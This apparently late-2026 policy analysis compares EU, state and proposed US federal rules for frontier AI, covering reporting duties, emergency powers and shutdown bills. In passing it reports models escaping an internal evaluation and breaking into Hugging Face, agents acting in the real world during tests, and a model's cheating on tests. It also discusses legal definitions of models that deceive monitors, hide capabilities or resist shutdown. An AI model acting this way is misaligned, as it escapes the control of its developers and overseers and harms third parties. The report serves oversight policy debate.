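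The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 of the Act lets it request further safeguards. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer ignores either request, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

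The power to withdraw a model covers only the European market. An American developer could comply by switching the model off in Europe while still selling it elsewhere and using it for its own research. The Act does not expressly give the Commission power to stop a training run, so European law protects considerably better against misuse by customers than against a model that escapes during development.

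### California

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law does not require a developer that finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model to tell anyone immediately (enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025).

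Two other duties should eventually lead the developer to disclose the finding. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results no later than the day it releases a model. Neither duty gives the state time to examine a model before customers have it.

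A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service could keep the theft from the state until somebody was hurt. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. Only one kind of incident requires no actual harm. In that case, a model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is doubtful whether OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would qualify. The models got past controls meant to isolate them, but nobody was injured, and the developer could dispute whether they used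 deception.

The definition of catastrophic risk, which New York and Illinois have copied, leaves a second gap. Each law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help from the model is enough for weapons, but for cyberattacks the model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that helps a criminal plan and carry out a devastating cyberattack, with the criminal directing each step, seems to fall outside this part of the definition. Much of the danger from offensive cyber capability comes from this kind of help. Legislators could close the gap by applying the wording on weapons to cyberattacks.

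One exclusion in the same definition is better drafted. It lets a developer disregard the risk from information only if people can already get that information from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A company therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer just because a rival's model gives the same one.

How the developer must respond to the danger depends on its framework. SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must then follow its framework. If the framework promises to halt development when security falls short, continuing development would break the law.

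It may not always be clear which promises are binding. OpenAI published a separate compliance framework in May 2026, but its promise to halt at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a court might treat both documents as binding. A company has a strong incentive to argue that only the more cautiously worded document, written by its lawyers, is binding.

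A developer can also change the promises in its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. As written, SB 53 would let a company find that its model had crossed a threshold, raise the threshold and release the model within days, then publish the justification afterward. The company would still have to publish the test results and could not make misleading statements about the risk, so outsiders might notice. But the law does not require the justification to be good. It was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and nothing in it would have prevented that change.

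SB 53 does not give anyone the power to stop a model. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and can pass them on, and the attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large frontier developer, and a much smaller share of the leading laboratories' revenue. The law leaves other legal duties in place, so the state can still bring cases on other grounds, as it has against OpenAI.

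Employees may be the most likely source of information about a breach. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators among the recipients, so it would probably not protect an employee dismissed for telling one too much.

### New York and Illinois

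New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Both laws define an incident the same way, so the shorter deadline does not apply to a capability that has not yet caused harm. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

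A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. It does not cover what the company's models can do, so the requirement does not work like a licence. The state can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

New York's law gives regulators a power that California's does not. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will administer the law and may consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. Without new legislation, the office could probably use this power to make developers report within days that a model had crossed one of their capability thresholds. The power covers reporting and publication, though, so the office probably couldn't use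 it to prescribe safeguards or delay a release.

Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it in early July. Large developers must register from January 2027 and publish a framework from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as the first in America to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its reporting deadline and maximum fines are the same as New York's, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

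From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result. It isn't clear whether a shared business venture, like the one between Anthropic and Accenture, would count as a financial interest.

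Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The auditors must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

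These audits will make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but they do not test whether the framework is any good. An auditor could certify that a developer had complied fully with a framework that required very little of it. The audits also come too late to affect most releases. If a company released a model in breach of its framework soon after one audit, the next auditor might not report the breach for a year, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model.

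All three states' laws use a compute threshold, which makes it hard to tell which models they cover. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had identified only three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about 15 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true number above 10²⁶ is probably higher, because outsiders have to estimate the compute of many models. This uncertainty also means a regulator cannot easily tell when a company has wrongly treated a model as exempt.

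### The stronger rules that lawmakers dropped

As first passed in June 2025, RAISE banned large developers from putting a frontier model into use when this would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. The state laws now lack this kind of duty. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention.

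New York has since removed the ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and she signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original article with one that contains no such prohibition. The aim was to align the law more closely with California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer in New York may now release a model that poses an unreasonable risk, as long as the developer files and publishes the required documents, doesn't mislead anyone and follows its own framework.

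California's legislature had passed a similar prohibition, SB 1047, in 2024. Its final text would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Developers also could not have used such a model themselves, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. This restriction would have covered many of the dangers from internal use that RAISE's ban on deployment missed. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models, and operators of large computing clusters to check their customers. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of at least $100 million, along with some modified versions.

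Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it can't fully explain the veto, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. SB 53 also includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future.

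CSIS concludes that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. Independent audits are a partial exception. An earlier draft of the Californian law, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement before passing the bill. Illinois adopted the same idea less than a year later, with an earlier start date and almost no opposition. A measure that fails in one state may therefore soon succeed in another, although no state has yet restored the ban on unreasonable risk.

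### Federal policy in the United States

No federal law requires a developer to report or mitigate a dangerous capability in a frontier model. The administration briefly considered a stronger measure in 2026. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, described a possible order under which companies would release models with major security implications only "after they've been proven safe". President Trump's order of 2 June, Executive Order 14409, instead set up only voluntary testing before release and did not authorise mandatory licensing.

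The federal testing centre, CAISI, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. It might therefore find a dangerous capability itself, but neither the agreements nor the executive order gives it the power to block a release.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reports that it has no legal force. A company that found a dangerous capability and ignored its auditor would face embarrassment but no penalty. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary and led by industry, while the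 states have adopted more concrete duties.

Developers have no federal duty to act when they discover a dangerous capability, but the government can still intervene through laws written for other purposes, as it did when it used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It may restrict a model suddenly, on legal grounds that a court could later reject.

The state laws may not last in their present form either. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the administration wants Congress to override the ones it considers too burdensome. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their duties, even the obligation to follow a published framework would disappear.

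### Disclosure or a required level of safety

The state laws make a developer keep its word, while the European rules also limit, though only partly, how much danger it may create.

| | Must the developer reduce the risk it finds? | When must it tell the authorities about a capability that has caused no harm? | Who can stop the model? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and Code** | Yes; Code signatories set the acceptable level | Before release, for signatories | The Commission, on the European market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
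| **California, SB 53** | Only as its framework promises | In a summary of internal risks, normally every three months; publicly by release | Nobody under this law | $1 million per violation |
| **New York, RAISE** (from January 2027) | Only as its framework promises | As in California | Nobody because of a dangerous capability | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Illinois, SB 315** (framework and audits from 2028) | Only as its framework promises | As in California | Nobody because of a dangerous capability | $1 million, then $3 million |
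| **Federal order and accord** | No | Never, unless it chooses to | Nobody under either document | None |

Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, object that California's SB 53 does not require a company to mitigate a catastrophic risk it has identified, even in a model already on sale. The law allows a developer to publish a framework in which it effectively admits to doing almost nothing. The group also points out that the law provides no systematic check on compliance, no agency that can update its requirements, and no emergency powers.

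This criticism is slightly too harsh, because a promise to mitigate becomes binding once a developer puts it in its framework. The criticism is otherwise sound, and the newer laws address only some of it. Illinois has added a check on compliance, and New York's office can expand what developers must report. The group held up RAISE as a better model because it required reasonable safeguards and banned unreasonable risks, but New York has since repealed those provisions, and no American law now sets a minimum standard for safeguards.

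The case for disclosure is that nobody yet knows enough to write good standards. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that a numerical limit could make a developer's duties depend on how testers score cheating. Publication lets researchers compare companies' methods and find out which ones work. METR and SaferAI could not have made their comparisons if companies had kept their frameworks secret. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) also presents the law as a way to build public trust while letting innovation continue. European legislators were similarly wary of writing detailed rules for a young technology, so they left the details to a code that is easier to revise than a statute.

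However, the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" (quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation) and called for independent verification of companies' claims. It gave the example of the tobacco industry, which had distorted the public's understanding of smoking.

Disclosure also works only if someone can act on the information. Customers can avoid a product with poor safeguards, and journalists can embarrass the company that sells it. Neither can do much about a model the company uses only internally, because reports on internal risk go to a state office that keeps them confidential. The office can't order changes either. Disclosure is therefore weakest against escape and runaway AI research, both of which can happen before a model has any customers.

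The immaturity of the science is a good reason to keep test scores out of statutes, but a much weaker reason to let a company release a model without adequate safeguards after its own tests have shown that the model could cause a catastrophe. Lawmakers could require reasonable safeguards in that situation and let the developer choose the tests and safeguards. Courts already judge whether people have taken reasonable care in fields where experts disagree. Companies would object, with some justification, that they could not know in advance what a court would consider reasonable, so a regulator would need to publish guidance and update it often. The law would also have to require serious testing, because otherwise the duty would give developers another reason not to look for the dangers that trigger it.

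## What pending bills and official proposals would require

Several proposals would give the US government an express power to restrict or stop a frontier model. Most would allow this only after an incident or when a catastrophe seemed close, and few would make a developer act simply because someone discovered a dangerous capability. In early December 2026 the two main bills were still in committee in the House of Representatives, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

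### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would create separate procedures for routine supervision and emergencies. A new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department would run routine supervision, and the Secretary of Commerce would decide on emergency orders.

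Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when releasing it and tell the department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers would also need a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have the strictest routine duties. They would have to hire a licensed evaluator to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards were adequate, including for models they use only internally.

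If the evaluator concludes from "emergent model capabilities" that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a new report to the under secretary and the developer. The developer then has seven days to tell the evaluator how it will respond and 21 days to tell the under secretary. The routine procedure does not stop the developer from using or selling the model in the meantime.

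The bill doesn't directly require the developer to carry out the evaluator's recommendations either. It punishes a developer that fails to hire an evaluator, give it access or file a response, but a response that promised very little would still count. The under secretary might be able to add the requirement by regulation, because the regulations on evaluators must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but a drafter should put it in the statute instead.

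The standard that evaluators would apply is also weaker than it sounds. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model that would bring $50 billion in benefits could pass despite a one in ten chance of causing $100 billion in damage, because the expected damage is $10 billion. Few people would accept that reasoning from the owner of a chemical plant, especially if the benefits went to customers and the damage fell on somebody else.

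In an emergency, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", so the harm itself need not be imminent. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

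Read literally, this requires the risk to be imminent, but not the harm. A company that sells a model able to help design a pandemic virus, with filters that don't work, creates a present risk even if nobody has yet tried to misuse the model. A model's capabilities could then trigger the emergency power. But a court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and ask for evidence of an approaching attack. The bill's usefulness against a newly discovered capability largely depends on which reading applies, and the sponsors could settle that by adding one sentence.

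The Secretary would start with a provisional order. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. Each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

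Every order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. If the developer applied to have the order lifted, the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover later models trained substantially on the restricted model's outputs, so a company couldn't escape it by distilling the model into a new one. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

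The FRONTIER Act would also fix two faults in the state laws. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a cyber weapon, even when a human attacker directs each step. Developers would have to report stolen weights or loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt.

Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. The revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not published the revised bill by the end of November, so it is unclear whether the emergency power would change.

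### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users and shut the model down. It covers a system if training it would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

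The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue an order through the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the company would carry it out. Despite the name, officials would not have a switch of their own. The response would have to be proportionate to the incident. According to Anadolu, a company might first have to limit access, reduce the system's computing power or disable one capability. It might also have to move customers to an earlier version, which would help a hospital or power company that depends on the model.

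The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident would be covered if a system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hid a capability or action from a monitor, pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident.

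A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

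Only one of the four kinds of incident requires a minimum level of harm, so an office assistant that deletes the wrong files while pursuing a goal nobody gave it might technically count. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over such a minor incident, but companies could end up filing thousands of trivial reports. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no condition for lifting it, so a company that fixed the fault would depend on the Secretary's discretion or a court to have the order lifted.

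### The incident that the Kill Switch Act might miss

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began during an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to outside customers, whereas one of the models involved was unreleased. The government might therefore have been unable to use the bill in response to the event that prompted it.

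One could reasonably argue that the models were no longer being red-teamed when they entered Hugging Face's systems, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and they had already left it. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could say that its evaluation was still structured after the models escaped. A company should not have to settle that question while its models are attacking somebody.

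The exclusion has a good purpose. Testers deliberately provoke models into hiding their abilities or resisting shutdown, and companies would have a reason to test less if every success counted as an incident. The bill could keep the exclusion for events that stay inside the test environment and remove it as soon as a model reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to take part. The Hugging Face break-in and the real-world actions that AISI's agents took during their tests would then count as incidents.

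The revenue test may leave another gap. It counts what a company earned from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means a particular model, a model released in July 2026 would have no 2025 revenue and would be exempt until at least January 2027. By then its developer might have replaced it. The Department of Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill tells it to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that, but counting all of a company's AI revenue would be simpler.

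For capability triggers, the bill's most serious limitation is that the Secretary could order companies to use their controls only after an incident had happened. The department would consider requiring companies to be able to apply graduated controls when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident, but the Secretary still could not order them to do so before one occurred. For example, if testers found that a model on sale could shut down a power grid, the Secretary could not use this bill to restrict it.

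### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for federal rules on advanced AI, and in the autumn it shared a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft as early and private. Under the June framework, the rules would apply to developers that build very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. The spending threshold would cover well-funded laboratories that do not yet have much revenue.

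Developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have 72 hours to report it. A dangerous capability that posed no immediate threat would therefore not trigger this deadline.

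The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The government apparently couldn't block a model for helping someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon, however many deaths were likely, although the FRONTIER Act covers both kinds of weapon.

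Only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. These limits protect developers well against an arbitrary order, but the judge might have only hours to assess evidence about a model's abilities that experienced testers find hard to interpret. The draft sets a much higher bar for intervention than Dario Amodei's November principles, under which an agency could block a model that reached a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Lawmakers who receive both documents have good reason to ask Anthropic which approach it wants them to enact.

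### Proposals for review before release

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a capability trigger among the introduced bills. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version of one, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk reports that the agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

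The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, and the developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. A finding about capability would therefore trigger required safeguards and a hold on release, without proof that harm is imminent. But the developer may release the model if the government misses its deadline, which is also a weakness of Amodei's proposed waiting period. The bill also doesn't cover internal use before release.

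Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act goes further, although it is only a framework so far. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that every AI company would need a public charter, renewed every ten years, and that Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and the burden of proof would shift to developers, who would have to prove the systems safe in isolated government testing facilities. The framework doesn't define an AI company, and it combines model safety with union rights and the break-up of large technology firms, which makes it harder to enact as a safety measure.

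Other proposals are less developed. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes as sweeping and bipartisan. Companies can't plan around the outline until it becomes a bill. California's recommendations of 18 November would have the state set baseline safety standards, which could lead to required safeguards before an emergency occurs. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature or an agency acts on them.

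A ban on superintelligence, such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would work like a capability trigger with no condition for resuming, because no safeguard would make a system at the prohibited level legal. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists such bans among the ideas attracting support from both parties. Compliance would be unusually hard to measure, because testing a finished system could reveal a violation only after it had happened. To be useful, a ban would need a lower threshold at which developers had to stop and prove that the next model would stay below the limit.

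### What would set each proposal off

The table compares the five proposals that describe how the government would stop or approve a model.

| Proposal | What sets it off | Who decides | What the developer must do | Deadlines, appeals and penalties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (emergency power) | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Provisional order up to 45 days, final order 90 days and renewable; hearing, then court; up to $10 million a day and prison | In committee; Trahan is revising it |
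| **AI Kill Switch Act** | An incident outside structured testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | Take proportionate steps, up to a shutdown | No expiry date; petition within 48 hours, court within 60 days; up to $20 million a day | In committee |
| **Anthropic's draft** | A near-term risk with the same casualty and damage figures, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Halt release or use | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours; the judge hears the case before any halt | Private draft |
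| **American AI Security Act** | A planned release, followed by a review of dangerous capabilities | National Security Agency | Carry out the recommended safeguards before release | 30 days, plus up to 30 more; release allowed if the government is late | In committee |
| **National AI Charter Act** | A planned release of a high-risk system | Federal authorities | Demonstrate safety and obtain approval | Charter renewed every ten years | Framework only |

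Of the five, only the American AI Security Act clearly makes safeguards depend on what reviewers find a model can do. The Charter Act would require approval regardless of what reviewers found. The FRONTIER Act might require a response to a capability, either through its evaluators or under a broad reading of "imminent". Anthropic's draft would require one only if the capability created a near-term risk of catastrophe, and the Kill Switch Act would not require one until something had gone wrong.

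Stopping a company's product is a drastic step that politicians can defend more easily when the danger is obvious. But a rule that allows intervention only then loses much of the advantage of testing. Suppose evaluators find in March that a model could help attack hospitals, but the government must wait until an attack seems close in June. The company could have added safeguards during those three months but did not have to. An emergency power is still worth having because tests will miss some dangers, but it should be in addition to a duty to act on the dangers that tests find.

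### Whether 50 casualties is too many

Some critics consider a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries far too high. A cyberattack that killed 30 patients and did $400 million in damage would fall below both the casualty and damage thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. Because the FRONTIER Act counts harm from a single incident, ten separate attacks that each killed 20 people might not qualify either, even if the same model helped with all of them. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed involved widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion.

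The figures describe harm that a model could foreseeably cause, so the government could act before 51 people are hurt. The Kill Switch Act has a lower threshold, ten deaths, but counts only deaths that have already occurred. A model that could plausibly kill thousands but has harmed nobody would meet the first threshold but not the Kill Switch Act's.

There is also a good reason to keep the threshold for a shutdown fairly high. A hospital scheduling system could contribute to several deaths through ordinary errors, and existing rules on medical products and negligence are better suited to such cases than an emergency order. If the threshold were a possible contribution to five deaths, officials could shut down nearly any model.

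These proposals use the same high threshold for too many purposes. Under the FRONTIER Act, it determines what a developer's framework must cover, what the evaluator checks and when the Secretary may intervene. A better law would use a lower threshold for reports and safeguards, which impose a relatively small burden, and reserve the higher one for stopping a model. It should also add up the harm from related incidents, since an attacker who has found a method that works is likely to use it again.

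### Whether the rules favour large companies

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, has argued that safety regulation can protect the largest companies from competition, because they can afford costs that would ruin a smaller rival. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take about 3 per cent of the annual AI budget of a developer that spent $1 billion over three years, but 0.03 per cent for one that spent $30 billion a year. Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape rules for their own benefit, and the suspicion that Anthropic is doing so is hard to dismiss because it chose to write its own bill.

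The proposals reduce this problem by exempting most companies. The FRONTIER Act would require a framework and a yearly audit only from developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It would require licensed evaluators only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. A start-up that adapts someone else's model would normally have no obligations, unless its own training was enormous. The Kill Switch Act would also require officials to consider the burden on small businesses.

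This answers the objection for start-ups but only partly for a company just above a threshold, which would pay the full cost of an audit while competing with much larger firms. A levy based on revenue or public funding for the tests would help. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether there are enough evaluators and whether they are independent of the industry. A shortage would probably hurt smaller developers most, since the largest ones could book evaluators years ahead.

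But the FRONTIER Act goes too far in protecting developers from wider coverage, because the under secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but never lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, the department could not lower the compute threshold to cover it without a new law. Drafters should let the regulator raise or lower the thresholds, with notice and a published reason.

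Companies can also capture regulation by making the rules weak. A large company may welcome a law that requires paperwork it already produces, overrides stricter state laws and lets the government intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent. Anthropic's draft has all three features to some degree. The test is therefore whether a proposal would ever force its author to do something it would rather not do. Amodei's November principles would do this much more often than the draft.

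### Whether emergency powers invite abuse

A government that can stop a model could use that power against a company it dislikes or to help a competitor. The June order that made Anthropic withdraw two models shows how quickly officials can act on evidence the public can't see. Lieu instead sees this kind of episode as a reason to pass his bill, arguing in an article that the government had to improvise with a trade law that offered "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world".

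He is right that if Congress refused to pass an emergency law, the government would still have older emergency powers, which lack suitable thresholds or procedures. It is more useful to compare each bill's powers with those, and on this point the FRONTIER Act is considerably better than the Kill Switch Act. It requires written reasons, a deadline and a condition for lifting each order. Congress would receive a copy within three days. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it.

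The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan emphasises this in its summary. This provision might have prevented the June order, but because it depends on the reason an official gives, a future administration could avoid it by citing espionage or trade policy instead.

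The FRONTIER Act would place weak checks on provisional orders. The Secretary would issue the order and then decide, personally or through an official they appoint, whether it was justified. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review it until a final order replaced it, which might take 45 days. The June restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this law could begin and end without a judge considering whether the evidence was sound. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

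Anthropic's draft avoids this by requiring a judge's approval first, but that delays the response when an agent may be spreading through outside networks. As a compromise, the Secretary could act immediately, but the order would expire after seven days unless a judge extended it. The judge would need technical help from someone who works for neither the developer nor the department. A company that turned out to be innocent would lose seven days of sales instead of 45.

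### Whether federal law would displace stronger state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office says the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

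Technology companies want one set of rules for the whole country. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, argued at a debate on 1 December that conflicting requirements are hardest on small businesses and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA also claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models, so it is of very little use in estimating the cost of three similar safety laws.

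State politicians reply that Congress has been slow and that their laws are the only ones in force. In June, 203 lawmakers from 42 state legislatures signed a letter against an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who signed the letter, said at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act overrides a narrower set of laws but has no time limit. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also opposed the June draft because it would restrict states' ability to act.

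Trahan's revision would make the federal rules a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. This seems the better approach while the federal standard is untested, because states could still correct a mistake by Congress. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that bars states from exceeding federal standards, and he is drafting his own bill that would set a federal minimum.

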